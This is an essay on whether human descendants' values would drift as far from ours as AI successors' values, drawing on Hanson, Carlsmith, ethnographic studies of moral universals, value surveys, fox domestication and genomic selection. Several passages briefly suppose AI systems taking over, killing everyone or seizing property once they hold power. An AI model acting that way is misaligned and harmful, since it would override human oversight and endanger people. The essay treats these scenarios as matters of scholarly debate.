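# Long-run value drift: would posthuman descendants be as alien to us as AI successors?

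## The claim that human descendants would be as alien as AI

Value drift is change over time in what a society or a lineage ultimately cares about. If human values keep changing, our descendants ten thousand years from now may care about things that mean little to anyone alive today. Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence mostly associate this danger with machines. They fear that AI systems will direct the future in place of humans and pursue ends that no human shares. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued since at least 2012 that human descendants present much the same danger, and that people who fear the machines' values but trust their descendants' have not explained the difference.

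Hanson made a short version of the argument in 2023, amid public alarm about ChatGPT. He started from three assumptions, none of them about AI. First, humans are culturally plastic, so similar newborns can grow up with very different values in different societies. Second, cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked those of technological and economic change. Third, those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concluded that our descendants will soon hold values and beliefs very different from ours. He called these future people "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for a system that does not pursue the goals its makers intended.

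He then compared this future with the scenario that worried his readers most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He found three differences. The AI successors come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting; the change happens faster; and a lone AI is less likely than a world of competing parties to respect the property of obsolete humans. Only the first difference concerns the successors themselves, and he doubted that it mattered much. Most people who answered him assumed that human descendants must share more of our values, but he thought they could say little about why.

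The fiftyfold figure is consistent with Hanson's older work in economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, the model gives a doubling time of about 6 years, though the economy of the time was doubling roughly every 15. Hanson attributed this gap to an unfinished transition. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. A fiftyfold jump from a 15-year doubling time is more modest and would make it double about every four months.

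Three periods are little evidence on which to base a forecast. Hanson's preferred version of the same method put the next jump at 1976 or 1996, dates already past when he wrote. In a revised version under the same title, Hanson (2000) claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new period within a century. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, found it unclear how much weight such long trends deserve.

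The argument can survive a slower economy, however, because growth affects how soon values change, while how far they can change depends on the plasticity assumption. Even slow drift would eventually make human values alien unless something limits them, in which case faster drift would only reach the limit sooner. The AI researcher Katja Grace raised the question of limits in one of several debates that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She suggested that people's instrumental values change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, changes little. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people often cannot tell which of their own goals are fundamental.

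Speed matters in the earlier version of the argument, Hanson's 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He described three long trends: human capacity grows, its growth accelerates, and values change faster when capacity changes faster. Since lifespans are not getting shorter, each person lives through more change, and old people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines might outcompete humans in everything and destroy what humans value as a side effect. Hanson reprinted the warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and argued that it applied almost as well.

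Hanson did see one way in which AI differed. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted designs transparent enough for their makers to specify stable goals, which nobody can do with children. Hanson called the wish to prevent unwanted change in this way "value totalitarianism". The approach would work only if every team building such systems agreed on good values, or if the first successful team stopped all the others. He doubted that it was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but granted that it was one of the options. One reader objected that quarrels between human generations cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that converting the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware would be a break with all of those generations. Hanson's three trends do not address this objection, which concerns how different values could become.

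### The main terms

The dispute is easier to follow with one fixed meaning for each of its terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value drift | Change over time in what a lineage or society ultimately cares about, whatever the cause | A people that ranked family duty above romance comes to rank romance first |
| Posthuman descendants | Beings that come from present humans by birth, modification or uploading, but differ greatly from them | Settlers on another planet whose ancestors rewrote their own genes |
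| AI successors | Artificial systems, not copied from any human brain, that come to direct the future in place of humans | Trained AI systems that run every government and firm |
| Alien values | Values whose full realisation would be worth little by a stated standard | A wish to turn all matter into paperclips, judged by someone who cares about love and art |
| Reflective endorsement | Approval that survives full information and careful thought | A slaveholder hears every argument, thinks it through and comes to favour abolition |
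| Selection | Change in a population because some variants leave more copies or offspring than others | People who want large families have more children, and the wish spreads |
| Moral universal | A moral judgement found in all or nearly all known human societies | "Return favours", if anthropologists find it nearly everywhere they look |
| Brain emulation (em) | Software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain, so that its owners can copy, speed up and edit it | A thousand copies of one lawyer work on a thousand cases |
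| Value fragility | The thesis that a small error in the values being optimised destroys most of the value of the result | A machine that understands pleasure but not variety repeats one pleasant moment for ever |
| Resampling | Replacing inherited values with a fresh draw from the range of possible values | A society picks its children's moral code by lottery |
| Lock-in | A state in which the values that steer a civilisation can no longer change | A world government sets up enforcement that no later generation can repeal |

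In Hanson's later writing, "drift" has a narrower meaning. *Our Big Oops* applies it to cultural change that has little to do with adaptive pressure. He thinks such change has become common because activists push for it, a few large cultures have absorbed many small ones, and cultures now rarely die. He said he was "scared" of it in a 2024 talk, according to a summary titled *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. So when he was calm about strange descendants in 2023, he meant descendants who fit their circumstances. He also uses "descendants" more broadly, to include AI systems. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) calls them our "artificial descendants", which assumes part of his conclusion.

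### Two different fears

Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" machines, or treating them as outsiders that deserve suspicion. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed the accusation. On this account, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values whose pursuit would make the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both claims, so he attributes the extra fear to partiality towards one's own kind.

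Hanson's argument about violence rests on institutions. In an earlier Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that punishment and social disapproval, rather than altruism, are mainly what stop people from robbing and killing one another, and that anyone who starts a violent seizure of wealth must fear becoming the target of the next one. He argued that AIs would face the same incentives. Carlsmith replied that Hanson takes too much for granted, since legal and social incentives may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power.

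Settling the dispute over violence would not settle whether the future would be worthless. AI successors could obey every law, let the last humans live out comfortable retirements, and then fill the galaxy with something nobody has any reason to care about. Hanson would then have been right about violence but wrong about worth. The reverse would be true if AIs seized power brutally but went on to build a civilisation as rich in love and discovery as anything human descendants would have made. Long-run value drift concerns worth, so the comparison between posthuman descendants and AI successors has to be judged on that basis.

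Even if Hanson is entirely right about how human descendants and AI successors compare in worth, that would not settle what to do. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until our descendants are like "paperclippers" to us, meaning agents that want only to turn the universe into paperclips. He argues that, for anyone who cares whether the future has value, human descendants would then need steering too. Equal alienness is therefore no reason to worry less about AI, and could just as easily be a reason to worry about human descendants as well. Carlsmith admits some discomfort with how much control over future people this would seem to require.

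### Three standards for calling values alien

The word "alien" has no clear meaning without a standard of comparison. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide the problem of aligning AI into a technical part, making systems act on an intended set of values, and a normative part, deciding what those values should be. The normative question also arises for human descendants, and it has at least three candidate answers.

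The simplest way to judge value drift is by what people want now, and drift does badly by that standard almost by definition. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson thinks that most people would at first be repelled by the world of a billion years from now, and that most would block large future changes if they could. But he also suspects that people who reject strange futures in the abstract might come to approve of them after living in them. Their first reactions may therefore reflect unfamiliarity more than the worth of those futures.

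Reflective endorsement corrects for that. Carlsmith uses the case of Aristotle, who defended slavery. On one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if we could explain why to him, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Abolition would then be a change in values, but not an alien one. Hanson does not accept this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, and then, Carlsmith points out, it is hard to see why we should copy their failure to control the future.

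Getting used to a new world can be mistaken for reflective endorsement of it, and so can the successors' own satisfaction. In another of the debates Lantz paraphrased, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supposed that Plato would find the present ordinary after a decade in it. He might, but ten years of social pressure could produce that result without any good arguments, and Plato's values would then have drifted along with everyone else's. As for the successors' satisfaction, almost any agent is glad that the process that created it did not produce agents with different values, and Carlsmith notes that this would be as true of beings devoted to maximising suffering.

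The third standard is an impartial good, such as welfare, which does not depend on what the judge wants. Grace came close to it when she told Hanson that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger, and nobody experiences anything, would lack what she cares about. Hanson finds such judgements hard to make. When Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pressed him, he said that vast uniformity would disappoint him and that he hoped for something complex and interesting. Complexity is also an impartial measure, but a future could have plenty of complexity and very little welfare, or the reverse.

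Human descendants might live long, happy lives but be indifferent to friendship. They would cooperate when it benefited them and feel no loss when a companion left. Most people now want friends and want their children to have them, so judged by what people want now, these descendants would have lost something large, though perhaps not everything, since people also want happiness. People's judgment after careful thought would depend on why they value friendship. They would see a serious loss if they concluded that friendship matters in itself, but no loss if they concluded that it was good only because it made people happy. If the impartial good is welfare, and welfare is happiness, this future is excellent. If welfare includes close relationships, this future is much poorer than it feels to the descendants.

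Suppose AI successors live the same lives as the human descendants and feel the same happiness. Judged by happiness, the two futures are equally good. A person who wants the future to belong to her own lineage would still prefer the human descendants. Some of the disagreement with Hanson comes from this choice of standard, and evidence about how AIs or humans will behave can't resolve that part.

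### What a comparison has to establish

Once a standard is fixed, the first question is how much each kind of successor differs from us at the start. Hanson complained to Aaronson that critics compare the strangest AIs of the far future with today's humans. He expects near-term AIs to be a lot like us and to grow strange only later, so he thinks a fair test would compare AIs and human descendants at the same date, or after the same amount of change. Critics who say the range of possible minds is vast deny that the two lineages start close together.

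The comparison also depends on what changes each lineage's values once it exists, and how strongly. Hanson attributes such change mostly to circumstance, with different practices succeeding and spreading as the environment changes. His most confident prediction is that descendants will be adapted to their conditions, whatever those are. Values could also be changed deliberately, since human descendants could edit themselves and developers can retrain AI systems.

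Whether something limits value drift may matter more than how far from us a lineage starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human descendants start one step away from us and AI successors ten, and that each lineage moves a further step away every century. After a hundred years they are two and eleven steps away. After ten thousand years they are 101 and 110 steps away, and the AI's worse start hardly matters. But if something in human nature stops the human lineage at five steps, the gap between the two becomes enormous and stays so. Hanson told Aaronson that his opponents need an asymmetry of this sort, in which AI would drift out of bounds while some core would keep our descendants within them whatever technology they used. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) made the same demand in response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The obvious candidate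 for such a core is human biology, which Grace suggested might limit what people can value. But it could limit only descendants who keep that biology, and many posthuman descendants would not.

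## Human cultures: how far moral values have varied

People in every known society have had much the same bodies and brains, so the differences between their moral codes give a rough measure of how far culture alone can move human values. John Locke thought culture could move them almost anywhere, and wrote in 1690 that for nearly every rule of virtue, some society condemns it. David Hume held in 1751 that people of all nations and ages have admired justice, courage and friendship. Hanson's argument works only if Locke was closer to the truth than Hume, at least over long periods.

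### What nearly all societies praise

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests how far moral values vary using a theory called morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve problems that arise when people could gain by working together but might fail to. One such rule is to return favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who helps someone loses 1 point and the person helped gains 3. Two people who help each other then gain 2 points each every time they meet. A cheat who accepts help and gives none gains 3 at the first meeting, but nothing afterwards if the partner stops helping. After two meetings, the people who help each other have 4 points each and the cheat has 3, so people who expect to keep meeting do better by helping those who help back.

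Curry and colleagues derived seven kinds of behaviour from problems like this one. They predicted that no society would call any of the seven morally bad, except where the behaviour interfered with some larger form of cooperation.

They tested the prediction on the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' accounts of hundreds of societies. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world, each described by a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders marked whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Only 761 did, which yielded 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief did not fear his victims. Seven other paragraphs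 about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

On average, the coders found 4.4 of the seven behaviours praised in each society. Thin records explain part of the shortfall, since the coders found more of the seven in societies that ethnographers had described at greater length. They found fairness praised in only nine societies, partly because they counted only praise for dividing something to settle a dispute and left out general praise of sharing.

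In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed English words for each behaviour, counted them in 9,653 paragraphs, and used the counts to predict what a human coder would have marked.

| Behaviour | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, predicted by machine | All 256, predicted by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 80% |
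| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the machine also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The machine's figures are too high for most of the behaviours, as the two columns for the same 60 societies show. It agreed with the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs, but high agreement was easy to reach because most paragraphs contained none of the seven behaviours. For family values, the human coders marked 138 paragraphs, while the machine flagged 579, 469 of them wrongly. A word count also gives the same score to a passage that praises family loyalty and one that condemns it. The larger study is therefore good evidence that people in many more societies talk about these behaviours, but the evidence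 that people approve of them still comes mainly from the original 60.

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. Pashtun adults in northern Pakistan encouraged children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues thought that such cases reflected conflicts between the seven values more than rejection of any of them. That may be right about the Pashtun, who admired the daring of the theft, but the !Kung seem to have placed little value on warlike bravery at all. The theory is also hard to refute with a single custom, because it allows any of the values to outweigh any other.

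### What the coding cannot show

The coders recorded whether people called a behaviour good, but not how much they cared about it. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family mattered more than the group in some societies and less in others. Revenge was an overwhelming duty in some places, while in others people gave it up to keep the peace. Their theory predicts such differences, because people who face different problems should value different solutions, but they could not measure them.

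Some of the categories were also broad enough to include opposite customs. Reciprocity covered both taking revenge and forgiving those who apologise, so a society of blood feuds and one of peacemakers could both count as examples. Respect for property counted regardless of what people were allowed to own, and Curry and colleagues note that in some societies people owned each other. A slaveholding society and one that had abolished slavery could therefore get the same mark. The instructions also biased the count slightly towards approval, because the phrase "property rights" alone was enough for a positive mark.

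The coding also did not capture whose interests count. Its example of respect for property was not stealing "from your group at least", which is compatible with stealing from everyone else. Psychologists have studied one part of this limit as moral parochialism, the tendency to judge a wrong less severely when it happened far away or long ago, or when authorities approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found the tendency to roughly the same degree in Seoul and Los Angeles. It followed earlier work in Western and small-scale societies, including *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015). Moral parochialism may be as widespread as the praise of reciprocity, yet many people who thought about it carefully would want to be rid of it, so even a universal value can fail the standard of reflective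 endorsement.

Researchers who look for a fixed list of values can also miss values that are not on it. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* criticises moral psychologists for using their theories as a guide to common patterns and neglecting ideas specific to particular places. In comments printed with the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom named the treatment of the dead, sexual conduct and plain hitting as omissions. The philosopher David Wong named ideals of a worthwhile life, such as personal autonomy and the graceful performance of ritual. Curry and colleagues replied to Wong that people have many goals, but only the cooperative ones are moral.

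That answer protects the theory but limits what we can learn from it about the long-run future. The seven rules govern how people treat one another while they pursue their aims, and provide little guidance on which aims are worth pursuing. Human descendants who were indifferent to friendship could still keep promises, repay debts and respect property.

The sample also covers a limited period. The sources appeared between 1704 and 2009, so the study compares societies that existed within a few centuries of each other and does not follow any of them through time. But some of these societies had long been separated. For example, the ancestors of the Aranda of central Australia and of the Highland Scots separated tens of thousands of years ago, and the coders still found four of the seven behaviours praised in each. If human values drifted without limit, such long separation should have produced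 at least a few peoples who despised loyalty or generosity to kin. Outsiders may have spread some values before the ethnographers arrived, but they are unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

### How much the same value can vary

Experiments give a better idea of strength than the archive does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found that average offers ranged from 26% of the sum, among the Machiguenga of Peru, to 58%, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Equal sharing is a common rule, and Curry and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence of that, but the results also show how much people's idea of a proper offer depends on where they live. An offer is an imperfect measure of values, though, because a selfish player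 who fears a refusal will also make a generous one.

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found that the weight people give to intention also varies greatly. They asked members of eight small-scale societies and two Western ones to judge wrongs committed on purpose or by accident. People in all ten took intention into account to some degree. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The same pattern of preferences appeared in every country, but the strength of those preferences varied substantially.

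None of these experiments followed the same society over time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) did, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. It converted answers to 40 questions to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages were spread in each round of the survey. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia.

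The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in its latest, about four decades later. In Pakistan, it rose from 32% to 49% between the first and latest surveys. Deference to superiors is one of the seven supposedly universal values, and people in both countries may well still call it good. A coder who recorded only whether each country held that value would have missed these changes in its importance.

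The average movement was much smaller than this. Across all the questions, a typical country moved away from the global midpoint by about 0.003 per survey round, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period. Most of the divergence was on questions that set individual freedom against obedience, and it levelled off in the last few rounds on the questions where it had increased most. Neighbouring countries also grew more alike. Forty years is too short to tell whether there is a limit to how far values can vary. But the survey is evidence against the idea that contact and trade will soon give all humans the same values, which would have made the values of human descendants easier to predict.

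### Is there a fixed core?

Some of this evidence fits Katja Grace's suggestion that instrumental values change while a core stays fixed. In Lantz's paraphrase of her debate with Hanson, she gave the example that she would not mind coming to like different foods, but would mind losing the wish to eat food she likes. When Hanson asked for an example of a change that worried her, she imagined AIs that wanted only to make a profit. He replied that people already want that. She thought people want profit for the sake of something else, such as being liked.

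Hanson doubted that Grace could know this, since people may want friends to find sex, or sex to impress their friends. He also described values as steps of increasing abstraction. A person might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music survived, and losing music if people still enjoyed something equally complex and difficult. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. He argued that past choices are little help because they reveal preferences only among options close to the ones people faced. Grace answered that no further principle was needed, because a person has a reason to preserve whatever she does value.

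Hanson's steps help to explain why both sides can cite the anthropological record. Almost all societies accept "repay what others do to you", but they disagree sharply about the more specific "avenge your brother's death". Grace can therefore find a shared core if she describes it abstractly enough, but doing so weakens her side of the argument. The more abstract a value is, the more confident we can be that human descendants will keep it, but the more likely it is that AI successors could satisfy it too. If she wants to preserve something more specific, such as romantic love, history gives us less reason to expect that even human descendants would have it.

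Conscious enjoyment, which Grace cared about most, may escape this trade-off, because it is abstract and yet an AI might lack it entirely. The ethnographic record cannot show how secure it is. Every person in every society had the capacity for it because of how human brains work, and no culture could have removed that capacity through teaching. The record is therefore very little evidence of whether humans would protect conscious experience if they could choose to live without it.

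Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, and he expected to feel the same about most past human civilisations. Hanson listed the changes that ancient people would have hated in our civilisation, including lost gods, neglected family lines, disrespect for elders and a preference for romance over family duty. Mowshowitz thought many of these objections would weaken on reflection. Ancient worship was partly a bargain, he argued, so a worshipper of Apollo who learned that the god gave nothing in return might give him up without regret. Hanson replied that people did not hold their attitudes to marriage, war or death for such practical reasons. Several items on Hanson's list, such as respect for elders and family lines, involve values that modern people still recognise but weigh differently. Mowshowitz's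 tolerance makes most sense if he minds a change in a value's weight much less than its complete loss.

### Technology and the societies that last

The cause of past changes in values also matters, because it may not operate the same way in the future. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, thinks technology has changed values more than random drift has. He argues that the tools available at a given time make some kinds of society more likely to appear and survive. Farming favoured settled states with steep hierarchies, and slavery became common. Much of the change in values came after foragers took up farming; they did not take it up because they had already become less egalitarian.

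Garfinkel guessed, intuitively, that the average society of 10,000 BC and that of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much if technology and the economy had not changed. Another participant in the discussion objected that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such quasi-random differences can matter and last, as the division between Christian Europe and the Muslim Middle East has for over a thousand years. He still expected technology to dominate over long enough periods, unless selection became much weaker, in which case drift would matter more.

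Some evidence suggests that values also influence economic change. The political scientist Christian Welzel studied what he calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, in 49 nations. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found that rising wealth predicted a shift towards these values, and that the values also predicted rising wealth. He estimated some of the earlier figures by extending later trends backwards, and his study covers decades, while Garfinkel's claim covers millennia. Still, the findings suggest that "technology first, values second" is too simple for modern societies.

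Garfinkel concluded that no generation has really chosen the future, and that none will while competition or drift remains strong. Nobody decided, for example, that farmers should replace foragers. Hanson would agree, and he gives a similar history of values. He thinks that foragers adopted "farmer values" under pressure, and that rich people have partly gone back to forager ways at home, with more travel and promiscuity, while remaining obedient at work. The two disagree about how far values can drift. Garfinkel does not think human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, and he thinks human biology biases people strongly towards certain values. AI systems need not have those biases, so he allows that the change AI brings could be much worse by our values than farming was by foragers' values.

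### Why the universals exist, and who would keep them

Whether the observed limits would hold for posthuman descendants or AI successors depends on what produced them. If Curry and colleagues are right, the limits come from problems that many kinds of agent would share. Agents don't need human bodies to gain from exchanging favours. AI successors with separate goals would meet repeatedly and compete for resources, so they might well honour contracts and respect property. Only care for kin looks closely tied to biology, since natural selection favours it when relatives carry copies of the same genes.

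But cooperation rewards treating others decently only if they have something to offer or some power to resist. In the bargaining models that Curry and colleagues use, rivals divide a resource in proportion to their power. Equally strong rivals get equal shares, while one nine times as strong as the other would take 90 units out of 100. Replying to Bloom, they add that people will regard harm as morally neutral in some contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Ordinary humans could have very little to bargain with in a world of far more capable successors, whether posthuman or artificial. A single AI with no rivals would not face problems of cooperation at all.

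Shared rules of cooperation would not guarantee shared goals either. Two agents that each wanted only paperclips could trade honestly forever and pass the test that coders applied to the 60 societies.

The other explanation traces moral universals to human bodies and emotions. Bloom thinks the wrongness of hitting people may be more central to morality than respect for property, and he notes that even the youngest babies psychologists can test react against physical harm. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* found that both Russian and Western participants judged a harm worse if it involved physical contact. This pattern looks more like a bodily aversion than a rule for mutual gain, though Curry and colleagues would say people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative. If such aversions depend on inherited feelings, AI successors would lack them unless they acquired them from people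 in some other way. Posthuman descendants who edited out pain, disgust or attachment might lose them too.

However, people can share an emotion without sharing the same values. Everyone can feel disgust, and Bloom traces much of sexual morality to it. Yet *Decoding morality across cultures*, PsyPost's summary of a large study of moral attitudes, reports that concern with purity varied more with culture than any other attitude measured. Human bodies may therefore rule out some moral codes but allow many others.

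The two explanations are compatible, and Curry and colleagues accept part of both. They think evolution gave humans feelings that make cooperation attractive, and that culture then added rules and institutions. Affection for friends is useful, but people also came to value friends for their own sake. Posthuman descendants without that affection might still find keeping promises worthwhile, for much the same reasons as AI successors would. Hanson told Grace that values with a function should survive as long as the environment rewards them, while values that arose as by-products have no such protection. Affection beyond what cooperation requires could be such a by-product. Existing societies cannot show what would happen to it, because all of them have had both problems of cooperation and the human feelings that evolved to deal with them.

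## Selection on inherited temperament: farm foxes and human genes

Animal breeding gives a better idea than records of human customs of how far heredity could change what people want, because people in every known society have inherited much the same feelings. Breeders can change a population's temperament by choosing which animals become parents, without training any of them.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

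In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia, selecting only for tameness. Trut, who led the experiment by then, reported the results of its first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. The team then sorted the foxes into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class tolerated handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined at people.

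By the sixth generation the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. In the later years, the team selected only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females to breed.

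Keepers gave the foxes no training and only brief contact with people, so the foxes did not learn this behaviour from them. In the 1960s the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between mothers of different temperaments. They estimated that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Selection also delayed the age at which pups first showed fear from six weeks to nine weeks or later, which gave selected pups longer to bond with humans.

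Trut herself wrote that the experiment's founding foxes were already tamer than their wild relatives, though popular accounts often say that Belyaev began with wild foxes. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs from there to Russia in 1928, and photographs from 1922 show him feeding foxes and holding one. Some of the friendliness that made the experiment famous therefore existed decades before it started.

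Lord and colleagues also rejected the claim that selection for tameness gave the foxes floppy ears, white patches and other features of domestic animals, since most of these had already appeared on the Canadian farms. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to them, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but calls their criteria for such features too restrictive. That dispute is mainly about the animals' bodies, and Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit a different pattern of social development. They warn that chance can greatly change gene frequencies in such a small population, but chance is a poor explanation for a steady rise in the one trait the breeders were selecting.

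According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the founding foxes were fearful, aggressive or both, and only a few reacted more mildly. Selection made this rare temperament typical in only a few decades because the genetic variants already existed. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the experiment ended.

It is also unclear whether the foxes acquired a new desire. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a report on animals kept for fur, concludes that domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour but leaves the basic drives intact. Domestic pigs still want to build nests. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to fear humans less, the birds became calmer but were just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust. The elite foxes may likewise have directed an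 existing desire for company towards humans.

If selection did the same to humans, it would probably make some existing temperament more common before it produced anything unrecognisable. That could still be a great loss. Most people would not want their descendants to be as docile and eager to please as the elite foxes, even if those descendants were happy.

### The breeder's equation

Geneticists predict the speed of such changes with the breeder's equation:

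R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average across a whole generation and its average among those who become parents, weighted by their number of offspring. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on predictably. R, the response, is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

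Suppose patience has a heritability of 0.4, and patient people have slightly more children, so the average parent is 0.02 standard deviations more patient than the average person. The next generation will then be 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 standard deviations more patient, a change too small to notice in a lifetime. After 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, the total change would be 8 standard deviations. If patience follows a bell curve, fewer than one person in a quadrillion today is as patient as the average person would be then. This calculation holds only if new mutations replace the variation that selection uses up, and the heritability and the parents' 0.02 advantage stay constant.

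Over a million years, or 40,000 generations, the same calculation gives 320 standard deviations. The standard deviation of human height is about 7 centimetres, so an equivalent change would make people 22 metres taller. The result is absurd, but it shows that lack of time would not prevent heredity from making our descendants alien. The outcome depends on whether selection continues in the same direction and has new variation to act on. If patient people had more children for 500 generations and fewer for the next 500, with the same differential each time, average patience would end where it began.

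The fox experiment shows that such a forecast can fail within twenty generations. Breeding from the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females gives a selection differential of about 1.7 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.35, the response should be about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, or 6 over ten generations. But if friendliness follows a bell curve of constant width, the rise in elite pups from 18% to 35% between the tenth and twentieth generations required a shift of only about half a standard deviation. Selection may have been less strict by then, and the foxes may have had less useful genetic variation left. Their scores were also only a rough guide to their genes. The equation works best for a single generation, and each further generation makes its assumptions less likely to hold.

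### Selection measured in human genomes

Geneticists can now measure selection on human behaviour, though only indirectly. They use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. They estimate each effect by comparing the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with data on a trait such as years of schooling.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated such a score for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. On average, women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in score, and men had 0.054 fewer. Women with high scores mostly had their children later, and the difference disappeared when births to mothers aged 21 or younger were excluded.

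Women had 2.84 children on average and passed half of their genes to each, so their contribution lowered the next generation's average score by (0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84, or about 0.015 standard deviations. The men's contribution lowered it by about 0.010. After allowing for the later births and checking the result against the scores of successive birth years, Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

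Schooling is not a value, but the score may partly reflect one. Women with high scores had fewer children even than other women with equally little schooling, so time spent in education cannot explain the whole effect. Kong and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the score captures some of people's tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. If they are right, Icelanders have become very slightly less genetically disposed to care about the distant future.

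The effect is close in size to the one in the invented example. Kong and colleagues calculated that the falling score would lower average IQ by 0.038 points per decade, or about 0.007 standard deviations per generation. But the score explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If the variants it misses behave the same way, the loss could be 0.30 points per decade. An analysis of IQ tests taken between 1932 and 1978 found that scores rose by about 3 points per decade, probably because of changes in how people lived. Over a few decades, then, selection had at most a tenth of the environment's effect, and in the opposite direction.

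Ancient DNA lets researchers follow selection over much longer periods. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. To separate selection from the effects of migration and chance, they tested whether the date a person lived helped to predict each variant's frequency after accounting for how the people were related. They found 479 places in the genome with very strong evidence of selection and estimated that there were more than 3,800 in total. Even so, selection in a constant direction caused only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency.

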